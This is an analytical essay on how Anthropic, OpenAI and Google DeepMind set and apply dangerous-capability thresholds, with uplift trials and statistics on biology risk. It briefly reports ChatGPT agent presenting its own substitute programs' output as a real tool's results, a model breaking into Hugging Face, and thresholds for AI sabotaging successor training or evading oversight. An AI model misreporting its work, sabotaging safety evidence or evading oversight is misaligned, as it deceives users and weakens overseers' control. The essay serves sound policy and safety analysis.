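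Under Anthropic's new wording, a model crosses the threshold when it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. This means that a well-resourced team could use the model to get all the way from designing an agent to deploying it, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain most of these terms. The team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes, and the specialists might number in the hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

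The May revision changes which models cross the threshold. In its change log, Anthropic writes that it "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and gives no further reason. It does not present the revision as a clarification, though it described its April 2026 changes to other parts of the policy as mostly clarifications.

Some invented numbers show how. Let p₀ be a team's chance of success without the model, pₘ its chance with the model, and pₛ its chance with a specialist in place of the model. Anthropic gives no formula, but one way to express the two ideas is:

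uplift = pₘ − p₀

substitution = (pₘ − p₀) / (pₛ − p₀)

Suppose the team has a 5% chance on its own, 20% with the model and 50% with the specialist. The model quadruples the team's chance, which many people would call substantial uplift. But it adds only 15 of the 45 percentage points that the specialist would add, so it is a poor substitute. To cross the new threshold, the model would have to bring the team's chance close to 50%, though how close is an open question.

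The new test is therefore harder to meet than a plain uplift test. It also excludes models that speed up specialists' work without substituting for the specialists, which the 2025 wording covered. For example, a model that lets a state programme's existing specialists work twice as fast is "substantially accelerating existing processes", but it doesn't meet the new test.

The new test may be easier for a model to meet, though, than the one in the 2025 appendix, where Anthropic defined substantial uplift as enabling people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a "world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". Replacing one specialist is a smaller achievement than turning entry-level biologists into a team of that quality. The attacker can also be less formidable, because a private group with a few million dollars is now enough. The model doesn't have to handle every step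 either, as long as the team can manage the rest without the specialist.

Anthropic made this change when its models already passed most of its quick biology tests, and a developer that rewrites a threshold at such a moment should explain why in more than one line. There is a decent case for the new wording. "Uplift" without a number can mean almost anything, whereas a specialist is a fixed point of comparison, and testers can give the specialist and the model the same problem. But they can do this only for parts of the work, and it remains a matter of judgement whether a model that matches specialists on those parts could replace one in a real weapons programme.

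### Plausibility inside the threshold

The weapons thresholds use "can" and "could", but in the same document Anthropic includes plausibility in its definition of the threshold for misaligned AI. This threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A system crosses the threshold when these conditions make it "plausible" that it could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems inside AI companies, where they might interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

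The wording is conditional on the system being "directed toward this goal", on purpose or by accident, so nobody has to show that it has ever sabotaged anything or wants to. Brennan and Southwood similarly define feasibility in terms of success conditional on trying. Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends partly on how people use it. The same model could cross the threshold at a company where it writes and reviews most of the code, but not at one that only uses it to answer customers' emails.

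Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model crosses this threshold make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is "merely plausible", the argument can be fairly simple and rest on what the model is unable to do. As the risk gets harder to dismiss, the developer needs monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access, and evidence about the model's tendency to deceive. Because the first obligation is light, such a low standard is easier to accept than one that led straight to a ban, which would be very restrictive.

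Anthropic's threshold for automated research mixes standards for how real the capability must be. A company's models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, meaning that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.

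Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double that rate brings two normal years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The baseline must be the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research, measured over at least three generations of models, so one unusually good release isn't enough.

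Anthropic's threshold sets a higher standard for showing that progress has accelerated than for showing that automation caused it, which makes sense. A company can measure its progress, but it can't rerun the year without AI tools to see how much they contributed, and more staff and chips would also speed up progress. If Anthropic demanded proof that automation was the cause, the threshold might never be crossed. Expecting the acceleration is enough, even if it hasn't happened yet.

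In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this threshold. Suppose slower growth in computing power would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools have doubled progress compared with what would have happened without them. Anthropic says this would not count, since the overall trend might continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. OpenAI's biology threshold, by contrast, depends on how much a model helps compared with what would have happened without it.

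For self-improvement, OpenAI gives its Critical level two separate indicators. The "leading" one is a research agent better than any human scientist. The "lagging" one is a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which an improvement the size of the step from o1 to o3 takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. The lagging indicator illustrates a drawback of requiring demonstrated achievability, because by the time OpenAI could be sure that the pace had lasted several months, it would already have built several new generations of models.

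### How much evidence is enough

The companies largely agree that a model's capabilities should be assessed without its safeguards. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, and may retrain the model for the test if it plans to publish the weights. In 2025 Anthropic tested models without their safety training because it assumed that attackers might get around the safeguards or steal the weights. Google defines its capability levels by the risk a model poses without mitigations.

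Developers say less about how sure they must be that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. If the model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached the level. If the model exceeds them, the group can conclude that it has, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts. Its decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI doesn't say whether the group must consider it possible, probable or almost certain that the model has reached the level.

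In its document for regulators, OpenAI accepts the limit on written tests described earlier. It says that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it.

OpenAI also uses "plausible" at two other points in its process. The framework applies to any new deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't already address, and when OpenAI chooses safeguards, it starts from the plausible ways the harm could come about. A plausible chance is therefore enough to start the testing, but OpenAI doesn't state how much evidence it needs to conclude it. The decision to start depends on the company's guess about a model it hasn't fully tested, and such guesses can be wrong. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been running its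 new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Anthropic held itself to a stricter standard in 2025. To keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, it needed a "compelling case" that it had identified the important threats and "strong evidence" that the model lacked the necessary skills. The burden was therefore on Anthropic to show that the model was below the threshold. In the 2026 version, Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report discussing whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment,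 and would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

Google DeepMind also relies on an overall assessment, which it calls holistic. This assessment draws on its early-warning tests and includes a comprehensive analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

The table compares the wording of the main thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Who uses it | Assumed conditions | Standard of proof |
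|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology | Give meaningful extra help that enables the creation of a known threat | Novices with basic relevant training | No refusals; compared with 2021 tools | Holistic judgement; confidence level open |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology | Enable a dangerous new threat, or complete the full cycle for a regulated or new one | An expert, or nobody | No refusals; tools and equipment for the full cycle | Holistic judgement; confidence level open |
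| Anthropic, lower CBRN threshold, 2025 | Significantly help to make or obtain and deploy a weapon | People with basic technical backgrounds | Funding, up to a year; compared with 2023 online resources | Strong evidence that the model falls short |
| Anthropic, known weapons, 2026 | Significantly help to make or obtain and deploy a potentially catastrophic weapon | People with basic technical backgrounds | Time and comparison open | Company's belief, argued in a risk report |
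| Anthropic, new weapons, 2026 | Substitute for scarce specialists | A well-resourced team | Compared with the best AI models of 2023 | Company's belief, argued in a risk report |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI, 2026 | Be able to commit sabotage that makes catastrophe more likely | The model itself | Heavy reliance and extensive access | Plausible |
| Anthropic, automated research, 2026 | Replace the research staff, or help to double the rate of progress | An AI developer | Up to about five times the cost, for replacement | For the doubling: observed or expected, with a plausible cause |
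| Google DeepMind, critical levels | Have the minimum capabilities for a foreseeable path to severe harm | People misusing the model, or the model itself | No mitigations | Holistic assessment |

Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected in 2025 that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI does require its advisory group to be "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient before it recommends deployment, but doesn't say how confident. The same objection applies to deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the group thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has reached the High level in biology. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross, and 40% is arguably short of likely. The best guide to what the group would do is OpenAI's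 statement, in its document for regulators, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold out of caution when it could not rule this out. OpenAI doesn't promise to do so again.

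## Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra protections against its use for biological weapons, while admitting they did not know whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. All three acted on some version of the "cannot be ruled out" standard.

Anthropic's policy already put the burden of proof on the company. Under the rule as Anthropic restated it that May, a model needs the stricter safeguards unless the company has determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Test results can therefore fall into three zones. Low results rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and the developer may keep its ordinary safeguards. High results show that the model has crossed it. When results fall in the middle, the developer doesn't know, and has to act as though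 the model had crossed the threshold until the developer finds out more.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which no earlier model had needed. Under the previous level, ASL-2, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests and defended their weights against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic intended ASL-3 for models that had crossed the lower of its two weapons thresholds, the one for novices.

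The tests gave mixed results. These are the main ones from the system card, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model.

| Test | Line set in advance | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% |
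| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, like an older model |
| Weapons knowledge questions | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A working design that also evades several screening methods | No design did both |

The planning trial came closest to measuring uplift. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the control group, 42% to users of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% to users of Opus 4. Every participant ran into critical failures.

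Opus 4's result was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company decided it was too close to that limit to rule the threshold out. This was sensible, because each of the two averages had a margin of 13 points either way. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

The trial also could not have shown that the threshold for significant added risk had been reached. It could only rule that out or leave the question open. The threshold was five times the control group's score or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which presumably means a gain of 80 percentage points. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much, a gain of 75 points.

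Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned Opus 4 for three days. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4's behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

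Anthropic released Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4 but under the old ASL-2 safeguards, although Sonnet 4 had scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, in the middle zone that was supposed to call for more evaluation. Opus 4 got the stricter safeguards even though one trial result was on the safe side of its threshold. Both decisions are defensible, because Sonnet 4 was only a modest improvement on a model that Anthropic had already cleared, while Opus 4 was a large one. But a reader could not have predicted the decisions from the thresholds and scores alone.

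Anthropic had decided on the protections before it had these results. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it judged far enough below the threshold, it chose to use the ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice in running them. It also observed that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold.

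It isn't clear whether the policy required the protections. Anthropic called the step proactive and noted that the policy lets it use a higher standard even when it isn't sure a model needs it. But it also wrote that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and under the rule as Anthropic stated it, that made the higher standard mandatory. The difference matters later, because a company can drop a voluntary precaution at any time but would have to show that the model is far enough below the threshold before dropping a required one.

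The protections were narrow. Separate language models, called classifiers, read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a small class of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences, because it expected an attacker to need help repeatedly over a long project. It did not try to block single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Slower systems check conversations afterwards, and a bounty programme pays people who report jailbreaks. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the weights. Anthropic still released Opus 4 to customers, and its uncertainty affected them only by limiting what the model would answer.

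### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

On several tests the agent was hardly better than its predecessors. It did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, though all the models beat the human average of 40%. It got the best score of any model for correcting faulty laboratory procedures, but this was still below the median expert's 42%. It improved more at research. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's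 earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but it also gave wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

OpenAI acted because its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and a series of small gains could take a model over the threshold without any one of them looking important. Suppose the threshold is 60 points on some scale, the current model is at 45, each release adds four points, and the tests can't reliably detect a difference of less than ten. A developer that asks only whether each model is noticeably more dangerous than the last will answer no every time, even though its fourth new model will cross the threshold. Anthropic had the same worry, which it called a "frog-boiling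 effect", so it did not count one of its biology tests as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below the next threshold.

In Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI said the company couldn't be sure that ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to develop a bioweapon, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI had the model refuse requests that might aid a weapons project and set up systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review. It later gave one of the GPT-5 models the same precautionary rating, in nearly the same words, in its system card, *GPT-5*.

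### Warnings before the threshold

Google DeepMind tries to act before a model gets that close. Below each critical capability level it sets an alert threshold, which should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In its current framework Google DeepMind doesn't give a formula, but the size of the safety margin follows from the purpose:

margin = rate of progress × time between assessments

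If scores rise by three points a month and the company assesses its models every six months, the alert threshold has to be at least 18 points below the critical level. If scores start rising twice as fast, the company must either double the margin or test twice as often. Google says it may adjust the thresholds or test more frequently when progress makes the margin too small.

In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold for weapons, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The company needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level. Google took a "precautionary approach" and released it with extra filters, usage monitoring and action against abusive accounts. It also acknowledged that attempts to make such weapons are prone to failure and require restricted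 materials and specialised skills.

A model can reach an alert threshold without reaching the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as did Deep Think after it, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it but remained below the critical level. Google's framework also lets the company respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. That may be right when a test turns out to have been too easy, but it also gives the company a way to rationalize ignoring a warning.

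Nobody yet knows how to calculate these margins well. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer that would cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Google's tracked capability levels as thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, whereas an alert only warns that a threshold may be near. A model reaches one of these levels when it is so good at understanding its situation and getting around basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The commentary calls this definition "notably vague" because it isn't clear which tests would show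 whether a model meets it.

### The case for precaution

The reasons these companies give combine into a single argument:

1. Tests can miss abilities that a model has.
2. The harm may be irreversible.
3. Proof that a model is dangerous may arrive too late to be of use.
4. The safeguards are affordable.
5. Therefore a developer that cannot rule out a threshold should apply the safeguards that go with it.

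Like Barnett and Thiergart, OpenAI treats test results as only a lower bound on ability. For example, Anthropic tested versions of its models without safety training on one virology task, then discovered that the finished versions did better. But tests can also overstate ability. Some of Anthropic's computational biology tasks had answers that a model could find in the literature or remember from training, and writing a plan doesn't test practical skills such as keeping cells alive. When ChatGPT agent could not run a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results, which would have badly misled a novice. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless. That is enough to support the argument, but it doesn't show that models are usually more dangerous than they look.

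The companies' main reason for not waiting is that the harm could be irreversible. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI refuses to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happens before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. The premise is strongest for a disease that spreads and weaker for cyberattacks. In recommending security levels for model weights, Google notes that defences against some biological and similar threats are hard to build, while automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a cyberattack. Caution can also do permanent harm. If a filter withholds an answer from a vaccine researcher during an outbreak, the lost time can't be recovered. That loss is usually smaller, because the researcher has colleagues and libraries, but it grows as the filter blocks a wider range of questions.

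Proof tends to arrive late. OpenAI was paying for laboratory studies of novices working on harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, but put its protections in place without waiting for the results. The risk is that provisional safeguards become permanent, since a company that already has them running has little reason to hurry a study that might remove them. Anthropic had said it might drop ASL-3 for Opus 4 if the model proved to be below the threshold, but nine months later it was still strengthening those protections. OpenAI did eventually report a firmer finding for a different model. In the system card for *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, which it developed for work in biology, it said the model's results "met" the High threshold. This fits OpenAI's view that its models were approaching the threshold, but doesn't establish that ChatGPT agent had reached it.

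The safeguards seem to have been affordable for developers, since Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only moderate computing costs. But they also restrict legitimate users. Anthropic accepts that its filters will inevitably block some legitimate requests. By default, OpenAI gives the general public high-level explanations but withholds step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory problems, which honest students also need. Both companies try to address this by offering fuller access to institutions they have vetted. However, Anthropic reserves its exemptions for organisations with which it has an established relationship, so they do little for a researcher at a small laboratory it has never dealt with.

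One objection to this conclusion is that a company could fail to rule out almost anything. The companies can reply that they require only adequate confidence and sometimes have it. Anthropic, for example, ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 and the stricter ASL-4 for Opus 4. The evidence for the Opus 4 decision was weaker, however. One expert had talked to the model for two days, and the model had clearly fallen short on four of six computational tasks. A sceptic could have said that this evidence did not rule out ASL-4.

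The objection also grows stronger as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, which was close to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. If the threshold keeps getting harder to rule out, the rule will eventually apply to every new frontier model and will no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

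Treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold can also make it unclear what the developer found. OpenAI had "decided to treat" ChatGPT agent as High, but Barak, whom *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes, called it the first model "we classified" as High, and Fortune's headline was that it could aid the development of bioweapons. Readers of the three would form different ideas of what OpenAI had found. The ambiguity can affect promises too. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. If Anthropic had not already replaced that version of the policy, whether the promise had fallen due would have depended on whether releasing Opus 4 "under" ASL-3 counted as reaching it. Similarly, the commentary *ChatGPT Agent* complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls that go with a High rating, and that outsiders could hardly check such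 a claim anyway.

By contrast, *Risky Business*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for rating the model High without definitive evidence. If people treated every precaution as an admission that a model has the dangerous capability, companies would take fewer precautions. A developer can avoid most of the confusion by reporting its finding ("undetermined") separately from its safeguards, and by stating whether it accepts all the obligations that come with the level or only some.

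### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, tests of models' biology capabilities supported neither low nor high risk, a position Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". In the post that explained its new policy, the company recalled that it had hoped each threshold crossing would be a public event. It would apply the safeguards itself, then use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to do the same. Instead, models approached the thresholds without definitively passing them, and the science of testing could not settle whether they had.

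The ruling-out standard allowed Anthropic to protect its own model despite its doubts, because a company that spends its own money on a precaution needs to convince only itself. But the standard could not show that the model was dangerous, so it gave Anthropic a weak case for persuading others. A competitor asked to take the same precaution can reply that nobody has shown the danger, and a government may want still firmer evidence before it imposes a duty on a whole industry.

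Anthropic gave two more reasons for the rewrite. The first was that governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The second was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security that could stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This undermines the premise that developers can put safeguards in place without an unreasonable burden. That had been true of ASL-3, but if a developer can neither rule out a higher threshold nor build the protections for it, the old rule would force it to stop. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply with them, but rejected this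 as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

### An argument in place of a level

Under the old policy, Anthropic chose safeguards according to whether a model was below a threshold. The new policy still has thresholds, but Anthropic now has to argue in its risk reports that the overall risk is acceptable, given what its models can do, who might misuse them and how well the safeguards work. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. *Section 2*, which summarizes part of that model's system card, likewise describes less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall assessment.

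A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability can still argue that its safeguards keep the risk low. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that its model could guide a novice through every step of making a weapon, and a 2% chance that a determined novice could get past the safeguards. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 1%. More biology tests might barely change the first estimate, but the developer can lower the second by improving the safeguards. That argument is only as strong as the evidence for the safeguards, and it fails completely if someone steals the model's weights.

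The new policy is also less binding. It requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety plans, but the company describes these as public goals it will grade itself on "rather than being hard commitments". With a preset level, even a badly drawn one, outsiders at least knew in advance what the company would have to do. A developer under commercial pressure can more easily convince itself that it is right when the decision rests on an overall argument.

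Anthropic updated the text in response to readers, some of whom had found the first version unclear. One passage on automated research could have referred to either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace. It also stated that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it to. This addresses the worry that the new policy might prevent a pause, but it does not address the complaint that the policy no longer promises one.

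The commentary on Google's framework was more favourable. It credited Anthropic with taking a step towards telling the public how much risk its models pose overall, and with committing more specifically than Google to bring in outside reviewers. Under the new policy, independent experts must examine a risk report in certain circumstances, with little or nothing blacked out, and publish their assessment of the company's reasoning. In February Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was testing the process. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

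## What can be shown about biological weapons capability

Fully demonstrating that a model helps people make biological weapons would require someone to make one, and no ethics board would approve that study. The standard of demonstrated achievability, read strictly, therefore can't be met. Researchers instead give people a substitute task, such as producing a harmless virus, writing a plan, or completing a few steps of a longer process. A developer has to judge how much it can infer about making a real weapon from results on a substitute.

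### What each kind of study measures

A knowledge test measures whether the model has the right answers. Specialists write most of the questions, in technical language, so a high score shows how well the model would serve someone who already knows what to ask. The test doesn't measure how well a user can work with the model. A novice may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer.

A planning trial, like the one Anthropic ran for Opus 4, measures whether people can get useful information from the model and organise it into a written plan. It doesn't measure whether the plan would work, because nobody carries it out. A plan can score well on most steps and still contain one mistake that would ruin the attempt.

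A laboratory trial measures what people can do with real cells and equipment. But the organisers supply the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The participants also work on something harmless and never try to spread it.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose better substitutes for dangerous tasks. Researchers would measure how similar tasks are, and trust a substitute only if people's performance on it predicts their performance on similar tasks. The paper's example of a strong prediction is one that explains more than a quarter of the variation in results, which is a weak standard for decisions about catastrophic harm. The method could expose a bad substitute but couldn't prove that one was good, because researchers have no results for the dangerous task to check the predictions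 against.

### A randomized trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. The participants then worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group anyone was in.

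The five tasks together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus, and measure an amount of genetic material. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed the middle three tasks. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

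For safety, the researchers designed the five tasks so that they did not form a complete process. Even a participant who completed all of them had not made a virus from scratch. This was clearly right, but it means the trial provides no evidence about whether a novice could carry out the whole process.

| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
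| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Keeping cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Keeping cells alive, among people with near-full attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task of this kind | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with AI models did slightly worse on the main outcome, by a difference of one person. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where AI users succeeded about six days sooner on average. AI users did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone they had assigned to a group.

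Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated a probability of about 85% that AI helps with a typical task, with a best estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement. They ran this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. They also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of them, which suggests that AI users got further even though they were no more likely to finish.

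The models were the best available in mid-2025, including Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3, with their safety classifiers switched off. The result therefore reflects how much those models could help a novice without their main filters. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since users with better tools or more practice might get more out of the same models.

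### What "no significant difference" can hide

Suppose a model doubles novices' true chance of completing a laboratory task, from 5% to 10%, and researchers test it on two groups of 76 people. On average, 3.8 people will succeed without the model and 7.6 with it. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 76 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 76) ≈ 0.043

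or 4.3 percentage points. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant only if it is about twice as large as this, or roughly 8.4 points. The true difference is 5 points, so the researchers will get a significant result only when luck exaggerates it, which happens about 21% of the time. In the other four trials out of five, they will truthfully report "no significant difference" for a model that doubles novices' chance of success. They would need about 435 people in each group to detect the doubling 80% of the time.

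Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates. They planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. With actual rates near 6%, the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds. The researchers put their chance of detecting one at about 36%, even though they tested only for an improvement, which makes an improvement easier to detect.

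The result is also hard to compare with a fixed threshold, such as the invented one used earlier of a 10% chance of success for a novice with the model. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 13%, so the trial doesn't show whether the models of 2025 would have crossed that threshold, even for these harmless tasks.

The interval for the main outcome ends at 2.62, so a fivefold improvement is very unlikely. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers choose in advance the smallest improvement that would worry them and then test whether the true effect is below it, instead of reporting that they found no significant difference. They use a fivefold improvement as an example, which would be a lenient choice for a biological weapon because a model that quadrupled novices' success would pass. Statistics can't determine where to set this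 limit, so a developer that relies on a trial to show safety should say what limit it chose and why.

### Plans on paper

Planning trials are quicker and cheaper, and developers can run them before a release, but they were still rare in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, lists only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial, the planning trial for Opus 4. OpenAI published a study of GPT-4 in January 2024, but that model is too old for the result to matter now, and Vaccaro and colleagues count the study among those with too few participants.

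Anthropic has since run harder exercises. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Section 2*, the unofficial summary of its system card, and those for Claude Mythos 5.2 from passages of its card that the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Model | Exercise | Main result | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Plan for acquiring a weapon, up to two days | Average score of 63%, against 25% with the internet only | Every participant made critical errors |
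| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Written virology protocol | 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 | Nobody produced a complete protocol |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Research plans, including one on viruses that infect bacteria | Graders thought the work would take 15 working days without the model, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

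These averages are hard to convert into a chance of success. The average number of critical failures fell by about a third, from 6.6 with the older model to 4.3 with the newer one. As an illustration, if failures occurred independently and at random, the chance of a plan with none would be e^(−average), which rises tenfold, from about 0.14% to 1.4%. Real failures probably cluster, since a person who misunderstands one step is likely to misunderstand the next, and a real attacker could also find and fix some of them. A moderate change in the average could therefore accompany a large change in the danger, or hardly any.

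In the bacterial virus exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours, or two working days, without the model. In a second exercise, on rare earths, 14 of 16 thought the same. If the graders are right, the model helped people do 15 days of work in two. But the plans were still not very feasible. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant or treating a minor variation as a new idea.

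The threshold determines which result matters more. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold is now based on whether a model can substitute for scarce specialists, so poor judgement matters much more than saving time. The same exercise would look considerably more worrying under a threshold based on uplift.

### Whether hands-on skill is the real barrier

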